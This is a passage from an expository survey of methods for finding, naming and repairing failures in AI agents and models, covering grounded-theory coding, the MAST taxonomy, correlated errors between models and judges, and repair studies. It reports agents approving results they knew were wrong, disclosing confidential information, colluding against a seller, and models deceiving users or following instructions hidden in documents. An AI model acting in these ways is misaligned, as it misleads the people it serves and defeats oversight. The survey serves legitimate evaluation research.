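One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This keeps the labels uniform, but they no longer reflect what the person wants. The participant could instead change the rule and regrade everything, which takes longer but gives counts that a team can compare.

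Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the participants' criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. A new model or prompt could therefore make the criteria change again. Their study was too short to test this. Either way, a team can't safely fix its failure categories before reading outputs, and it shouldn't trust counts from a first pass.

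### From log entries to categories

In grounded theory, a method from sociology, researchers build categories from the material in three steps, called open, axial and selective coding, and return to earlier material as the categories change.

Suppose three agents produce a monthly report on garden nests. One searches the records, one writes the text and one checks it. The table shows six invented log entries and how a team might code them.

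| Log entry | Open code | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asked about May, and the searcher fetched April's records | Wrong month | Bad data |
| 2. Nest 12 had no record, and the writer gave it four eggs | Invented count | Bad data |
| 3. The user asked for a table, and the writer produced paragraphs | Wrong format | Request not followed |
| 4. The user asked for "small nests", and the searcher chose those with few eggs without asking | Guessed meaning | Request not followed |
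| 5. The checker approved the report after reading one page | Partial check | Weak checking |
| 6. The checker noticed that the totals were wrong and approved the report anyway | Finding ignored | Weak checking |

In **open coding**, the team reads each entry and gives it a short label that closely describes what happened. It compares every new entry with the existing labels and adds a label only if none fits. For example, if the team already has the label "partial check", it can reuse that label when a checker skips a table at the end of a report.

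In **axial coding**, the team asks how the labels are related, then merges, splits or drops them to produce the third column. Some decisions are debatable. For example, entry 1 could also go under "request not followed", because the user asked about May. The team therefore needs a written rule, such as "a mistake in the fetched records counts as bad data, even if the request was clear". Two people then label new entries separately, and the team sharpens the definitions wherever the two disagree.

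In **selective coding**, the team looks for a core category that connects the others. All the mistakes in this log reached the user because no agent properly compared the report with the request and the records. If the team chose "no comparison before delivery" as the core category, it would lead a developer towards a better checker. If the team instead used the stages of the work (reading the request, fetching data and checking) as its core categories, the same log would suggest three separate repairs.

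The team stops when new entries no longer lead to new categories, a point known as saturation.

### MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues used grounded theory to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025. It covers systems in which several language-model agents share a task. Experts coded 150 traces and arrived at 14 failure modes in three groups:

- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys its task or role, repeats steps, or loses the conversation history.
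- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent doesn't ask for clarification, withholds information, or ignores what another agent has told it.
- **Task verification:** an agent stops too early, doesn't check the result properly, or approves a wrong one.

The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. A language model then applied the categories using their definitions and examples, and its kappa with the experts was 0.77. With its help, the collection grew to more than 1,600 labelled traces. Most of the labels therefore came from the model, which agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. An overall kappa can also hide poor agreement on a rare failure mode.

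Careful annotators can disagree about how to categorize entry 6 of the nest log, in which a checker detects wrong totals and approves them anyway. Approving a wrong result is a verification failure, but the checker's action also contradicts its own reasoning, which MAST lists as a misalignment between agents.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, October 2026) applied MAST to systems in which a cheap model can consult a stronger one. A judge model gave each failed run one primary failure mode and listed any others that occurred, and people checked a sample. Listing the other modes keeps information that ErrorMap loses by recording only the first major error.

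### Language models as coders

Experts need a lot of time to read 150 long traces, so later teams have handed much of the coding to models. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) studied about 1,000 reports by agents that search the web and write up what they find. Five language models from different companies did the open coding. Software then found pairs of labels with similar embeddings, and a language model merged them where appropriate, leaving 51 concepts.

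People had a larger role in the axial coding. In each of three rounds, three experts separately labelled a sample of 24 or 54 runs, then spent about five hours resolving their disagreements. The team ended up with 14 failure modes, grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation. Generation accounted for over 39% of failures and retrieval for over 32%.

The models' instructions included concepts from MAST and another earlier study, so any similarity to MAST is weak evidence that both teams independently found the same failures. To test for saturation, the team coded only 36 runs by two other agents and found no new category. But a failure mode that occurs in one run in 50 would be missing from a sample of that size about half the time.

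The team's published scores need some care. For each group of failures, the score is

$$S=|D|\cos\!\left(\frac{E}{|D|}\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

where *E* is the number of errors and |*D*| the number of tasks, here 100. Because a cosine falls slowly at first, many errors cost few points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent scored 89.8 for reasoning, which looks like about ten errors but corresponds to 29.

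In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and try again. They chose six broad categories in advance, such as "reasoning" and "consensus", then had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, summarise 3,211 failed debates and tag the errors. Tags that fitted no category formed clusters, which could become new labels. The finished taxonomy has 24 labels under the six headings, some of them divided further.

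To check the taxonomy, three people described the errors in each of 200 failed debates before seeing it. The taxonomy had a detailed label for 93.4% of the errors they described. It couldn't influence what they noticed, so this is a good test of its coverage.

The annotators then applied the taxonomy. Each debate could have several labels, so Pitre and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels both people chose divided by the number at least one chose. If one person picks "premature consensus" and "correction ignored" and another picks only the first, the index is 0.5. Average agreement was 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed labels. The automatic labels had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.84 against the final human labels. F1 is a different measure from the Jaccard index, so these figures don't show that the model was more consistent than people.

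Unlike kappa, the Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement. According to the automatic labels, 94.9% of failed debates had a recovery failure and 83.4% had a consensus failure. With categories this common, annotators would often agree by chance, so a Jaccard index of 0.82 is less impressive here than a kappa of 0.82 would be.

### Which step was the failure?

A category says what went wrong in a run, but a developer also has to know where. Suppose a longer trace of the nest agents contains these steps:

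- Step 1: The searcher misspells "robin", gets no results and corrects the spelling.
- Step 4: It fetches April's records instead of May's.
- Step 7: The checker notices the April dates but approves the report.

The first error, the misspelling, did no harm. The decisive error, meaning the one whose correction would have saved the run, is arguably the wrong month, but correcting step 7 would have saved the run too. A developer could improve the search or the checker, but can't tell from the trace alone which fix would be better.

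Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, labelled every step taken by models that answer questions about supplied texts, so they didn't have to choose among them. They counted a step as faithful if the text supported every claim in it or the claims followed logically from the text. To find categories of failure, they had a language model write free-form criticisms of individual steps, and it flagged more than 30,000. An algorithm sorted 86% of these criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight categories. Four concern faulty inference, such as reversing cause and effect, and four concern the use of evidence, such as contradicting the text.

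Three judge models then labelled the steps of about 160,000 traces. All three agreed on whether a step was faithful in 79.2% of cases, but on the error category in only 62.1%. This may be because one error can fit two categories. In the earlier nest summary, the claim that the robins laid nine eggs contradicts the record, but nine was the number recorded for the blue tits, so the claim also fits "confusion", a separate category for facts attached to the wrong subject. Two of the three judges were also Qwen models, so even unanimous labels may contain shared mistakes.

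For the test set, Pham and colleagues picked 437 traces on which the judges disagreed and had people label them. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.75 for the category. This is high for difficult cases, though the annotators could first reject traces that seemed unsuitable.

Of the test traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The share might be different for ordinary traces, but this one is high enough to show that a bad step is often not why a run failed. Anyone who reads only failed runs may therefore blame bad steps that didn't cause the failure.

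The remedy is to label successful runs as well. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 debates that ended correctly and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. The table compares these debates with failed ones.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |

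They conclude that the main problem is often the failure to correct a mistake, not the mistake itself. This is supported by reasoning errors being equally common in failed and successful debates. If the labelling model had looked harder for faults in failed debates, it should have found more reasoning errors there too. However, the difference in recovery failures is partly a matter of definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its errors.

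In their own experiments on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Raising the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents that investigate technical problems, using MAST's categories. For Gemini 3 Flash, "incorrect verification" occurred in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% of failed traces and 50% of successful ones. Here too, the label partly restates the outcome, because approving a result is incorrect verification only if the result is wrong. But since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful traces also have the label, it is a poor explanation of a failure on its own.

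A more direct way to find the decisive step is to correct it and run the rest again. Suppose 18 of 20 reruns succeed when the developer supplies May's records at step 4, but 8 of 20 succeed without the correction because the searcher sometimes picks the right month. The correction then raises the success rate from 40% to 90%. A single successful rerun would be very weak evidence that the correction helped. Ma and colleagues ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that the pattern of which agents interact stayed fairly stable, while the order of their calls varied. Step 4 of one run may therefore have no exact counterpart in the next, so it is safer to compare stages of the work than step numbers.

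Sometimes the trace doesn't contain the evidence of a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a legal agent that listed an expert's report as "not provided" when another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report. The statement looks like an honest limitation unless the annotator knows what the other agent's files contained. Those files play the same role as the students' notes in *MonitrLLM*.

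### Do the categories survive a change of system?

MAST covers agents that share a goal and usually a workspace. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and cannot see each other's files. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios and matched each mode to its nearest equivalent in MAST.

| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example |
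|---|---|---|
| Same failure | 5 | An agent files its result while another still owes it an answer |
| Same failure in a more acute form | 6 | An agent drops a price limit when it passes on a task |
| Changed meaning | 2 | An agent reveals private information |
| No equivalent | 7 | Buyers' agents collude against a seller |

The verification failures carried over best, since all four have an equivalent in MAST. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case where an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Even when an agent noticed a contradiction, it often did nothing. In one simulated security incident, an analyst agent correctly identified the compromised machine and objected that the lead agent had isolated a different one. The lead refused to change its decision, and the analyst then entered the wrong machine in its own record.

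A taxonomy is hardest to reuse when its failure modes change meaning in the new setting. In MAST, withholding information is a failure, but it may be part of a negotiator's job, and the corresponding failure is revealing too much. In one dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the seller's agent had disclosed confidential findings, and a separate judge of its conduct gave it 4 out of 10. An annotator can't label withholding or disclosure without knowing whom the agent represents and what it was allowed to say.

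Shekkizhar and colleagues say that three of MAST's modes (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) do not arise when each agent keeps its own history. The claim about repeated steps is doubtful, because they also describe agents that keep asking the same colleague after hearing that a document is unavailable. They proposed the new taxonomy and did the matching themselves, and they note that the matching is approximate. If other annotators matched the same 20 modes without seeing the first result, their level of agreement would show how much the matching depends on judgement.

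A smaller attempt had similar trouble. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches three failed forecasts by teams of agents to MAST. Two fit well. In one, the agents suppressed a correct minority view, and in the other, later agents didn't check whether earlier ones had found real evidence. The third, in which the agents drifted towards a middle value, has no clear equivalent. The paper assigns it to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, but MAST defines that mode as withholding information. Two papers can therefore use the same code for different failures, so anyone comparing their counts should check the written definitions first.

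## Do discovered failures hold for later models and help repair them?

Finding and naming a failure takes a lot of work, so it matters how long the finding stays useful. A failure that many models share is more likely to appear in the next model, and a repair that works for one model may also help others that share the failure.

### Two measures of shared failure

In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) compared the errors of 40 image classifiers on ImageNet. They measured overlap by intersection over union, which for two classifiers is the number of photos both get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. The overlap was typically over 80% within a family of similar models, and they reported that it was above 40% across all the classifiers.

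The second figure, 40%, is best read as the typical overlap between the failures of two models. It can't mean that all 40 models share 40% of their failures, because ResNet-152 misclassified about 18% of the test photos and the weakest model about 57%. Even if the weakest model made every one of ResNet-152's errors, their overlap would be only 32%. Two classifiers that each got a random 25% of photos wrong would have an overlap of 14%, so 40% is far more than chance. Some photos are hard or mislabeled, and almost every classifier fails on them.

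*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models, pairs of models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

The 40% for classifiers and the 42% for language models look alike but measure different things. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong:

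| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Overlap of failures | Agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 5 | 4 | 5/35 = 14% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Pair 2 | 15 | 5 | 15/25 = 60% | 5/15 = 33% |

The two models in Pair 1 rarely fail on the same questions, but when they do, they usually make the same mistake. The models in Pair 2 fail on the same questions but make different mistakes. How often models fail together helps predict where another model will fail, and how often their mistakes match helps predict what it will answer.

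*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) uses a measure closer to the one for classifiers. All 37 language models in that study failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. Failures shared by every model are therefore much rarer than failures shared by two.

More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed, compared with 60% for two average models. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error.

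### What shared errors do to a judge model

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60, of which 55 are among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of those. The judge then credits the weaker model with 55 + 9 = 64 right answers instead of 60. Judges consistently overrated models weaker than themselves in this way, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it got wrong itself.

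Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simpler case in which two models each decide whether a fixed claim is true. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims are accepted by both. With an error correlation of 0.36, this share rises to 9.8%. Choosing a second model with a correlation of 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 15% of false claims has about the same effect (8.1%).

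This explains why a judge from another model family helped so little. In tests on 15 open models, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. When the verdicts were read another way, it rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them. Both comparisons used verdicts read from the models' internal activations, so the effect on written verdicts could differ.

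Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. This is a metamorphic test of the models as judges. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

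Adding more models has limits too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but this is little evidence of collective knowledge, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

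In a search for failures, errors that the judge shares with the model are worse than random ones. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will pass the faulty outputs, so the search will miss that slice entirely. A developer who replaces the model with a newer one from the same family but keeps the judge may not notice that the failure is still there.

### Which failures on an old list still occur?

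*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys published failures. It sorts them by the kind of reasoning (informal, formal or about the physical world) and by the kind of failure (fundamental, limited to an application, or a lack of robustness, where a small change to the prompt changes the result). Much of the evidence comes from models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, so the survey shows that a failure once occurred, but testers have to check whether it still occurs in later models.

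Their list includes counting as a fundamental failure. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. They defined a model's capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the highest capacity they could measure was 627. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a model's limit and then collapsed.

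Most models would therefore appear to have solved counting if tested on ten items, but none would if tested on 1,000. The median limit rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. Reasoning before answering made no difference to the median model, although it used 224 times as many tokens. The limit also depends on the format. One model counted 89 copies of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs.

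Giving the model a counting program may not be enough. When two models had to copy the sequence into a tool, they made mistakes after a few hundred items, so the program would have received the wrong input. The program would work if it could read the original text directly.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, the "zero-error horizon", which is the largest problem size up to which a model solves every instance. Most models in Dai and Fan's study made their first error, an isolated one, below their measured capacity, so their zero-error horizons would be lower than that capacity. The horizon is more useful to someone who needs every count to be right.

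**Theory of mind** means working out what other people believe. A standard test asks where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. According to Song and colleagues, GPT-3 largely failed such tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of them, so the original failure had mostly gone, but it returned when small changes in wording made the tests harder. These models are now old, so finding out whether current models make the same mistakes needs a new test.

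Reasoning models' accuracy on the **Tower of Hanoi**, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, collapsed as researchers added discs. The survey notes a published objection that the experiment's design may have lowered the scores. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. A model that must write them all out can run out of output space even if its method is correct.

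### Long text in images

Writing long text is a newer example of a failure that has changed as models improved. No generator succeeded at it in FineGRAIN's tests. *TEXTCANVASBENCH* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators on 1,600 designs such as posters, slides and menus. The median design requires 240 characters and the longest 8,423. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the generators. The first two columns come from an older test, LongText-Bench, whose English prompts mostly ask for a few dozen words.

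| Generator | Older test, English | Older test, Chinese | Letter shapes | Complete text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 44.6 | 0.8 | 50.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | 60.7 | 0.5 | 71.0 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 94.3 | 94.6 | 84.2 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 96.4 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 70.8 | 99.0 |

Newer generators have nearly solved the older test, and the best also draw well-formed letters in the new one, but reproducing all of the required text remains harder. GPT-Image-2's scores for complete text and for meaning are hard to reconcile, because a picture with nearly 30% of its text missing or wrong could hardly convey 99% of the intended meaning. The model that transcribes the pictures may make mistakes, which would lower the text score. The meaning score may also be too high, because it leaves out pictures on which the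 judge couldn't settle every question. Scoring the original designs, which contain all the required text, would show how much transcription errors lower the text score.

The remaining errors are also harder to spot. Seedream 5.0 Pro changed a storage drive's 2 TB to 2 KB, and another generator labelled the correct GDP growth figures as inflation. To test whether longer text causes such errors, Zhaoqianqian and colleagues kept four facts fixed in each of 12 scenes and increased the total text from 256 to 1,024 characters. Accuracy on the fixed facts fell by 23 points for Boogu and 13 for Seedream. GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro hardly changed, and got 189 and 191 of 192 facts right. In these two models, 1,024 characters no longer reliably produce the failure.

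A failure list would stay useful longer if each entry gave the size at which the failure begins, such as the number of items or characters. A tester could then rerun the original prompt, increase the size until the new model fails, and see how far the limit has moved.

### Training a classifier on pictures of its weak slice

Chegini and Feizi also tried to repair the classifiers' errors on objects in unusual places, such as a wallet in a jungle. They split each model's errors into two halves and kept one half for testing. They used ChatGPT to list unusual backgrounds for each class, and CLIP to find the background that best matched each error in the other half. They then used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of the class against the most frequently chosen of these backgrounds, and retrained only the classifier's last layer on the original photos and the generated pictures.

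For ResNet-50, this fixed 27% of the errors kept for testing, compared with 11% for pictures generated from the class name alone, so naming the background helped. The paper reports a gain of about 21% or more for all models, but its detailed results are lower for several families, including 13–14% for the SwAV models.

They checked for side effects only by measuring overall accuracy, which can hide new errors. ResNet-50's accuracy on separate test photos rose from 76.3% to 76.7% after retraining. It had been wrong on 23.7% of those photos, so if retraining fixed 27% of these errors too, that alone should have raised accuracy by about 6.4 points. The actual rise of 0.4 points would then mean that, on about 6% of all the test photos, the model was right before retraining and wrong afterward.

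Some of this exchange happens with any retraining, because photos near the borderline between two classes can flip either way. A set that contains only errors can't get worse, so it shows only the gains. A fairer test would count gains and losses on all photos that match the weak slice, and then look for slices that got worse. Giving the generated pictures more weight in training fixed more of the errors but lowered overall accuracy. Sagar and colleagues' fine-tuning of an image generator similarly reduced one failure but left another combination as the worst.

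The repair did transfer between related models. Pictures based on one model's errors fixed roughly three-quarters as many errors in other members of its family as pictures based on those models' own errors. Reusing the pictures saves work when a developer maintains several similar models, but the result doesn't show that they would help a later generation with a different design.

### Retraining a language model where its attempts fail

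In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) searched these attempts for phrases of three to six tokens that appear mostly in failed ones. One such phrase for OLMo2-1B, a small open model, was "Let's recheck". Only 5.6% of the attempts that contained it ended in the right answer.

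The phrases probably don't cause the failures, but they show where an attempt has gone wrong. The researchers found passages with these phrases in the original training data, trained the model on 35 million tokens of them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of text with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OLMo2-1B scored 38.2% after the repair, 36.2% with the control text and 37.4% with no extra training, averaged over three runs. The repair beat the control in 10 of 11 settings, but most settings had only one run, and scores vary by about a point between runs. Wang and Chen treat the repair's 0.8-point gain over no extra training as noise.

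One would expect a small gain. In one analysis, the telltale phrases appeared in about 7% of attempts. Those attempts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest, and made up about 9% of all failures. Raising their success rate to 44% would add 1.4 points to overall accuracy.

The repair also didn't work entirely as the diagnosis suggests. "Let's recheck" appeared nearly four times as often after retraining, and attempts that contained it still succeeded only 6.3% of the time. Retraining helped more with missing skills. Qwen3-4B had failed all 56 attempts that contained "the inverse of A", and after retraining it succeeded on half of the 2,219 that did. Because the phrase had become so much more common, part of this gain may come from its appearing on easier problems.

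Wang and Chen tested for side effects on eight maths and science benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.5%. Training on 35 million tokens chosen from its own failures raised this to 40.5%, but a billion tokens lowered it to 18.8%. Text chosen from OLMo2-1B's failures lowered it to 29.1%, although the difference disappeared after brief reinforcement learning. These benchmarks are close to what the repair was meant to improve, so they can't show whether it harmed other abilities, such as translation or refusing dangerous requests.

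### Automated researchers and side effects

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to repair ten failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and following instructions hidden in a document. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods for small open models, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the scores to improve the next attempt.

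A method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closes half the gap. For each failure, the agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. This requirement mattered because training against a single benchmark didn't produce a repair that generalised.

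For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers submitted ideas without seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

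During the search, the evaluator checked each method for side effects on general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. It rejected a method if the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's new score on any of these lay below the old score. On a 500-question benchmark where the retrained model got 60% right, the interval would extend about four points either way, so a three-point drop would pass. An agent that tries many methods may also settle on one that does harm just below the threshold, or in an area that nobody measures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm unmeasured abilities.

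Repairing one failure can also worsen another, and the three ability tests might not detect this. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and had to improve the model on all ten failures at once. The team rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% in the simulated conversations, close to the released model's 72%. The team did not test whether these gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
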